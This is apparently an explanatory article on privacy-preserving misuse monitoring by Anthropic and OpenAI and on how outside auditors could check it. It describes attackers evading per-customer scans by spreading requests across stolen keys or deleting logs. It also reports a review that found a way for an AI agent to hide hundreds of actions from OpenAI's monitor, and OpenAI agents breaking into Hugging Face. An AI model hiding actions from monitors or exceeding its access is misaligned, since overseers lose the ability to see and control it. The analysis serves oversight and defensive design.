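Under Anthropic's system, the 20 requests end up in the bank's cloud storage with the employee's normal work. A scan might detect the change in hours and subject and alert the bank. Its security team can check whether the employee was on shift, call her and cancel the key. Anthropic couldn't do this even if it could read every prompt, because it doesn't know the bank's staff or their projects. But as Help Net Security pointed out in September, the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and if nobody at the bank looks until morning, the thief may already have finished.

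OpenAI's system works similarly when the bank stores the data. OpenAI might suspend the key while the bank's staff are asleep. But a signal such as "cyberattack, high severity" doesn't show whether a thief or an authorised security tester sent the requests, so suspending the key could interrupt legitimate work.

Under Private Retention, the scanner has less data to examine if no single request raises a flag. OpenAI doesn't say how large its sample is. If it kept one request in ten at random, it would keep two of the 20 steps on average, and none in about 12% of such attacks.

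Private Inference alone wouldn't reveal that a thief was using a bank's key. Attestation lets a customer verify the provider's software, but it doesn't identify who is using the customer's key. With a working key, the thief would get the same privacy as the bank, so OpenAI would still need some way to monitor for misuse.

### When the customer is the abuser

The same systems work much less well if a criminal registers a company, passes the checks and becomes the customer. Anthropic's software would then send its alert to the criminal, who would learn which transcripts had triggered it. The criminal could report that everything was fine and change tactics.

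The alert that Anthropic also receives is therefore essential, because it lets Anthropic question the customer, look at account metadata or stop the service. But Anthropic would be acting on a category and a set of identifiers, and the evidence would be in the suspected customer's own storage. On Bedrock, AWS can ask a customer about suspected misuse and suspend access if the customer doesn't reply.

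A criminal might also delete the stored prompts or withdraw the key before a scan. Neither company explains in its announcement what happens then. Anthropic's API already rejects requests for Fable 5 from organisations without the required data retention, and it could also reject requests from customers whose logs a scanner can't open. That would stop further use but wouldn't recover the missing evidence.

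OpenAI is in a similar position, though the severity rating should help it decide which customers to question first. If it needs to investigate a severe risk, it can withdraw ZDR and let its staff read flagged content. But it must give written notice first, which warns the criminal, and withdrawing ZDR probably wouldn't give OpenAI access to older prompts in the customer's own storage.

Private Inference would make such an investigation even harder, because OpenAI couldn't read new prompts as they arrived either. Depending on the design, OpenAI might have to remove the customer from the service to protect others. That may be acceptable if it offers the service only to organisations it has checked carefully.

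These cases suggest that the systems work better against threats to a customer than against threats from the customer itself. Most large customers are presumably honest, and their staff can often judge a flag better than the provider could. With the rare dishonest customer, safety depends more on checks before approval, blocks on individual requests and the provider's willingness to act on limited evidence.

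### Linking attacks across customers

Anthropic justified its retention rule partly by the need to compare activity across accounts. Its September announcement says the new system can monitor "across time and accounts", but doesn't say whether those accounts can belong to different customers.

Attackers can evade separate scans of each company's data by spreading their requests across companies. Suppose a scanner raises an alert after ten suspicious requests, and a thief uses keys stolen from five companies to make 40 such requests, eight per company. None of the five scans would raise an alert, but a scan of all the data together would.

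Providers can reduce this gap in several ways without collecting the prompts in one place. They still have metadata for every account. If all five keys suddenly send requests from the same network address, Anthropic can see this without opening a conversation. The payment records and timing that exposed the networks copying Claude would also be available.

Once one customer confirms an attack, the provider could also add the attack's pattern to every customer's scanner, much as antivirus companies distribute the signatures of new viruses. With 30 days of stored prompts, each customer could then check whether the same attack had reached it earlier. This would work well for known attacks but wouldn't help find the first instance of a new one.

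To find new attacks, scanners could send the provider a coded fingerprint of each suspicious prompt. Matching fingerprints would show that two customers had received the same text, but changing a single word would prevent an exact match. Fingerprints that still match after rewording reveal more about the content. A stronger method would use confidential computing to examine several customers' logs together and release only the matches. Each customer would have to agree to let the software read its data, and a bank's lawyers might object to processing the bank's prompts alongside a competitor's, even in a protected area.

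Linking across customers is therefore possible, but neither company has publicly described a method for doing it with content it can't read. The loss is limited because most accounts aren't in these programmes, and the providers can still search those accounts' logs, including those of an attacker who uses only free accounts.

### Appealing a flag that nobody at the provider can check

False flags are inevitable when misuse is rare. In these systems the customer's own staff usually review them. At a bank, for example, an employee with the right clearance reads the flagged conversation instead of someone at the AI company, which improves privacy. But if the provider wants to restrict the account and the customer says the software made a mistake, the provider cannot read the conversation to check.

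OpenAI says customers can respond to false positives by investigating with their own records and, if they appeal, choosing to share relevant information. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few other details about how it would handle false positives. Anthropic relies on the customer to review the case and report the result.

A software company can probably show OpenAI a harmless piece of code, but a law firm may have no right to reveal a client's confidential plans. The firm would then have to choose between its duty to the client and its access to the model. A dishonest customer could also remove incriminating lines from a transcript before sharing it, so the provider can't assume the transcript is complete.

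The provider could solve this last problem by storing a fingerprint of each exchange when it happens. The fingerprint doesn't contain the text, but if the customer later shares the exchange, the provider can recompute the fingerprint and detect any change. For customers who can't share anything, an independent reviewer bound by professional secrecy could read the conversation and return only a decision. Neither company has announced such a procedure, and an expert reviewer would cost more than an automated second check.

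Anthropic also promises not to use the stored data to train its classifiers. This protects customers, but Anthropic must then rely on their reports to learn which flags were wrong. If a classifier flags the way pharmacists write about lethal doses, hospitals may have to dismiss the same kind of alert repeatedly until Anthropic corrects the classifier.

### Checking what the scanner looks for

A customer that agrees to a search for malware doesn't want the same software to look for news of a merger or a competing AI product. Anthropic responds that the customer controls access to the storage and can keep an audit log, and that the data is used only for automated safety monitoring. The log can show how many conversations a scanner opened and when, but not what it searched for.

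In the abstract for the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI employee Tetali argues that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can give strong technical guarantees about how data is accessed and processed. Attestation could prove that only an approved scanner had opened a log. But someone would first have to examine that scanner, and providers are reluctant to publish classifiers that attackers could study. Providers would also need new approval for each update, which could delay the response to a new attack. Neither company said, when announcing its monitoring system, that customers can verify the scanner this way.

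Limiting what the scanner can send out is a simpler protection. If OpenAI defined 20 types of risk and five levels of severity, an alert would have 100 possible values and could carry less than seven bits of information, about as much as one typed character. Leaking one page of text through the scanner would take thousands of alerts, and the customer, which also receives them, would probably notice.

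However, even one alert can reveal a secret if OpenAI has changed what a category means without telling customers. An alert labelled "fraud" could mean that the customer was planning a takeover. Customers could test for this by sending invented merger plans and seeing whether they cause an alert, but they would detect only the searches they thought to test for. Anthropic receives metadata as well as alerts, so it is harder to calculate how much information leaves a customer's storage.

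### Could ordinary users have this?

Neither monitoring system is available to consumers. Exame reports that nothing changes for personal Claude accounts, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports the same for the Free, Plus, Go and Pro versions of ChatGPT, which never had zero data retention.

Part of the reason is practical. Anthropic's customers need a cloud account, someone to manage the keys and staff to review alerts. Few people who use a chatbot for everyday questions have any of these, and they could lose their chat history if they lost the key.

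Alerts are harder to handle for individual users, who have no equivalent of an employer to review them independently. If Anthropic sent an alert only to the user, the person suspected of misuse would be the one investigating it. A consumer version would therefore have to give the provider enough information to act. It might also have to let a human reviewer see the conversation before the provider closed an account or called the police.

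Confidential computing could support such a design without requiring users to run anything. Apple's Private Cloud Compute already processes some AI requests from iPhones on servers that Apple says its own staff can't inspect, and the phone checks the server's software automatically. A chatbot provider could similarly store chats in encrypted form and let only approved software scan them. If the software found a serious threat, it could release that conversation to a reviewer and keep the rest encrypted.

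The provider could then read some conversations, so this promise would be weaker than the one businesses get. But it would improve on an ordinary log, where only company rules and access controls stop staff from opening unflagged chats. Users would still need to know what counts as a serious threat, and a government could press the provider to add other subjects to the list. If the phone accepted only publicly listed software, outsiders could see that the provider had changed the software, though not necessarily what the change did.

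How soon this happens may depend on cost and capacity. Shekar, who leads OpenAI's Private Inference project, called the November trial a first step towards private intelligence for everyone and said the company was acquiring more confidential computing capacity. OpenAI has not announced a consumer version.

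## Who checks how providers monitor?

A ChatGPT user can't see whether OpenAI catches most of the fraudsters who use its models, or whether a chat deleted in May is gone from its servers by July. An outside auditor would have to check misuse detection and privacy separately, because a provider could be very good at finding misuse and still let its staff read any chat, or could protect chats carefully and miss most misuse.

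### The evidence an auditor needs

To test detection, an auditor needs conversations already known to be misuse or harmless. Experts can label a sample, and the auditor can count how many of each kind the provider's classifiers flag. The auditor can also open test accounts and ask for prohibited help. If the auditor sends 300 disguised requests for malware and the provider misses 60, the estimated miss rate for that kind of request is 20%, give or take about five percentage points.

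Test accounts show whether the classifier flags misuse, whether the flag reaches a reviewer, and whether the reviewer acts on it. But an auditor generally can't legally upload real images of child abuse. Someone at the provider also has to know about the test so that nobody reports the testers to the police, but that person can't tell the reviewers.

To check privacy promises, the auditor needs other evidence. The auditor can search the log of which employee opened which chat for a flag or another permitted reason behind each entry. To test deletion, the auditor can write chats that contain an invented phrase, delete them, wait 30 days and watch the provider search its storage and backups for the phrase. Interviews with staff matter because an employee may paste a chat into a spreadsheet or a message to a colleague, and the access log doesn't record who reads it there.

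### What existing oversight covers

In transparency reports, providers mostly count their own actions. OpenAI's published totals for child abuse reports and government requests, for example, don't show how much misuse it missed. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires many online services to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, and OpenAI lists DSA reports for 2024 and 2025. But the EU wrote that law mainly for content that people store or publish through a service, and it is unclear how far it covers private chats with a model.

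Anthropic holds a certificate for its procedures under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. It also hires independent assessors to examine its cybersecurity. Such assessors can test whether employees without permission are locked out of a database, which is useful evidence about privacy. Neither the certification nor the security assessment normally measures how many fraudsters a classifier misses.

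Evaluators who work inside the companies see much more, but little about users. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data. This keeps another group of people from reading users' conversations, but it also means METR can't check those conversations for missed misuse or wrong flags. Anthropic could still show METR a log of staff access to chats with customers' details removed, but it has not announced such a review.

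Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture comes closer to checking how users are monitored. The work described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) includes testing model safeguards, which could cover the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Evaluators can test these classifiers with invented attacks, so the results would help show how well they detect misuse, but not whether the privacy promises are kept.

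OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Apollo will look for signs that models work against their developers and assess whether OpenAI would notice. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine "monitoring", which here means watching a model during OpenAI's largest run of one type of training. None of the four has announced a study of how OpenAI monitors its users.

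An earlier review shows what such a study might find. For three weeks in July and August, one researcher each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for an agent to hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Since two outsiders found such a gap in three weeks, a similar visit to the team that monitors users would probably be worthwhile too.

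Data protection authorities have the strongest powers over privacy. Under the GDPR, they can demand information, carry out audits, enter a company's premises and see the personal data it holds. They could run the deletion test themselves. They could also demand the internal report on data retention that Anthropic says its staff sent to company leaders on 29 March 2026, just over two months before the 30-day rule. It might explain why Anthropic chose 30 days. An authority has less reason to measure a classifier's miss rate, although it may need to know whether a log helps detect enough misuse to justify keeping it.

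The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or by examining its source code, and appoint independent experts. It can also restrict a model's sale and order its provider to reduce a serious risk. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because providers of the most capable models must reduce serious risks, the Commission could ask how well their classifiers catch people who seek help with biological weapons. Ordinary fraud and spam would be harder to bring under these powers, and snooping by employees is mainly a matter for the data protection authorities.

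| Form of oversight | Can it check detection of misuse by users? | Can it check privacy promises? |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency reports | Counts of reports and requests, rarely error rates | Hardly |
| Security certificates | No | Partly, through access controls |
| METR at Anthropic | Not on real conversations | Not announced |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Possibly, with invented attacks | Not announced |
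| OpenAI's four assessors | Not in the first phase | Not announced |
| Data protection authorities | Only as far as a privacy case requires | Yes |
| European Commission, under the AI Act | Yes, for the most serious risks | Only indirectly |

Regulators can legally examine much of how providers monitor users, but the Commission does not appear to have published an evaluation of any provider's monitoring. The evaluators already working inside the companies mostly study the models' own behaviour.

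### Why a random sample has to be so large

An auditor with access to real conversations might simply read some at random. This works badly for rare misuse. If a share p of all conversations break the rules, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of finding none in n conversations falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An auditor who reads n conversations and finds no violation can say, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean conversations, the rate is probably below one in a thousand. To rule out a rate of one in a million, the auditor has to read about three million conversations.

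At one minute per conversation and seven hours a day, that would keep 32 people busy for a working year. They would also read almost as many private chats as the provider's own reviewers did in a year in the earlier worked example. Checking what the classifiers miss is even harder. In that example, the classifiers missed about 100 serious cases a day, or one conversation in ten million. To rule out a rate that high, an auditor would need to read a sample of 30 million conversations and find no serious cases. These figures assume that the readers recognise every violation, including the ones disguised as fiction.

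Auditors therefore have to choose where to look. Suppose half of the 100 hidden cases are among the million conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold. An auditor would then need to read only about 20,000 of them to find a case. Reading these conversations wouldn't find a clever attack that received a very low score, so auditors also need test accounts.

Attacks for such tests are getting faster to produce. Anthropic built software that attacks its biological-weapons classifiers and compared it with entrants in its paid bug-hunting contests. In 24 comparisons, the software beat the best human entry 23 times and tied with it once. It needed a day or two, while the contests took weeks or months. An auditor with similar software could repeat the test whenever a provider changed a classifier. So far, Anthropic has run the test on its own classifiers and judged the results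 itself.

Another AI model could also read the three million conversations and pass on only the suspicious ones. It would raise some false alarms, as any classifier does, and it should come from a different developer, because a provider's own model may miss the same things as the provider's classifiers. Three outside researchers did something similar after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". People would have to check a sample of what the model dismissed as well as what it flagged.

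Wrong flags and broken privacy promises are much easier to measure because the auditor can sample from fewer records. If one reviewed flag in 12 is real misuse, a random sample of 1,000 reviewed flags would measure that share to within two percentage points, and a person would already have read all of those chats. The 3/n rule also applies to access logs. If an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen entries and finds a good reason for each, fewer than about 0.3% of the entries in the log are likely to be improper. This doesn't help if a dishonest employee can open chats without leaving an entry.

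### Checking without copying private chats

Cryptography can make it hard to change an access log undetected. Each new entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, and every evening the provider sends the latest fingerprint to an outside party. If an employee opens a celebrity's chat on Monday and deletes the log entry on Thursday, the log will no longer match the fingerprint sent on Monday evening. Web browsers already rely on a related design, Certificate Transparency, to expose falsely issued security certificates for websites. An auditor would still have to confirm that the log covers every way of accessing the chats.

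An auditor can also submit questions about the data and receive only the answers. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for every conversation. The researchers received counts and descriptions of groups of conversations, while the conversations themselves stayed on Anthropic's servers.

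The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people had delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. The Oxford group found that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in the same conversations as pushback from users. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. Anthropic could not stop these outside researchers from publishing results it disliked. But they studied how people use Claude, and none of them tested whether Anthropic catches misuse.

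An auditor could use the same tool for that purpose. Claude could answer "does this person want help with fraud?" for each conversation, and the auditor could compare the answers with the provider's flags. The pilot revealed several obstacles:

- A badly worded question produces misleading groups. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question entirely for this reason. Its guidance warns that if a question makes Claude name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even when nothing is wrong.
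- The researchers could not read the conversations to catch such mistakes. They practised on WildChat, the public collection, but some questions that worked there failed on real Claude traffic, which is less casual.
- Anthropic removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, because they described how users had got around its safeguards. For a study of office work, this loses little. An auditor of those safeguards would want exactly these groups.
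- It was slow. The partnerships began in February and the results came out in August, and Anthropic found the work hard to scale.

The three studies excluded business customers and API traffic, so an espionage campaign run through the API would not have appeared in any of them.

The pilot also included a privacy audit, described in Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). Anthropic gave researchers at Imperial College London the group descriptions it planned to publish, $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks to identify a user, but they could not. They were, however, able to link one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. In response, Anthropic planned much larger minimum group sizes. The audit is better evidence than a company's word that its summaries are anonymous.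 But it covered only the published summaries, not how Anthropic stores chats or which employees can open them, and Anthropic defined what counted as a successful attack.

Users can also give their own chats to researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, recommended in *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) that AI companies build tools for this. Donated chats will rarely reveal crime, since a fraudster has no reason to donate. They could be good evidence of wrong flags, for example if nurses donated chats in which a chatbot had refused to answer questions about drug doses. Europeans could also help test whether providers delete chats, because they have a legal right to a copy of their data. For example, 300 volunteers could each delete a chat and request their data 30 days later. If none of the copies contained the deleted chat, the failure rate would probably be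 below 1%, though the provider might still have left a copy in a backup that it didn't search.

The DSA gives researchers a stronger right. They can apply to a national regulator, which checks their independence and data security and can then require a platform to give them non-public data for research on serious risks in the EU. The regulator can require them to work in a secure environment, so they need not take copies away. But the right covers only platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. If a chatbot were designated as a search engine because it searches the web, most chats might still be out of reach, since a long conversation about a divorce, for example, is not much like a search. Nobody appears to have published a study of chatbot conversations obtained in this way.

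### Independence and redaction

Audits that a company arranges for itself can miss a lot. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to have its privacy programme assessed every two years. The accounting firm PwC judged that Facebook's privacy controls were effective from February 2015 to February 2017. During that time, Facebook learned that an outside developer had passed data on millions of its users to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The public learned how serious this was from newspapers in 2018.

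METR's work at Anthropic shows what a more independent reviewer can add. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" how much the company's AI development was speeding up. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

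Accenture's position is weaker, since Anthropic pays it and Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' access, funding and independence. It likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. One large difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner, and Anthropic accepts that the comparison is imperfect, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes.

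Another way for a provider to control an evaluation is to choose whom the evaluator may talk to. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised evaluators employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages and that Apollo may speak freely only with approved staff. OpenAI answers that assessors can ask to speak to others and that no standards for this work exist yet. In a privacy audit, letting the provider pick the interviewees would be a serious flaw, because the provider could leave out an employee who knows, for example, that chats were copied into a spreadsheet.

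The companies also have reasons to keep parts of a report secret. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they fear evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other developers go faster and so increase the danger.

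Redaction does less damage when readers know about it. METR was allowed to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In the summer review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, by contrast, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently reveal what OpenAI had cut. Apollo's newer agreement lets Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

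In an audit of user monitoring, a provider could fairly withhold a classifier's exact threshold or the wording of a successful jailbreak, since criminals could use either. It would be much harder to justify hiding the share of test attacks the classifier missed, the share of its flags that were wrong, or the number of times an employee opened a chat without a good reason.
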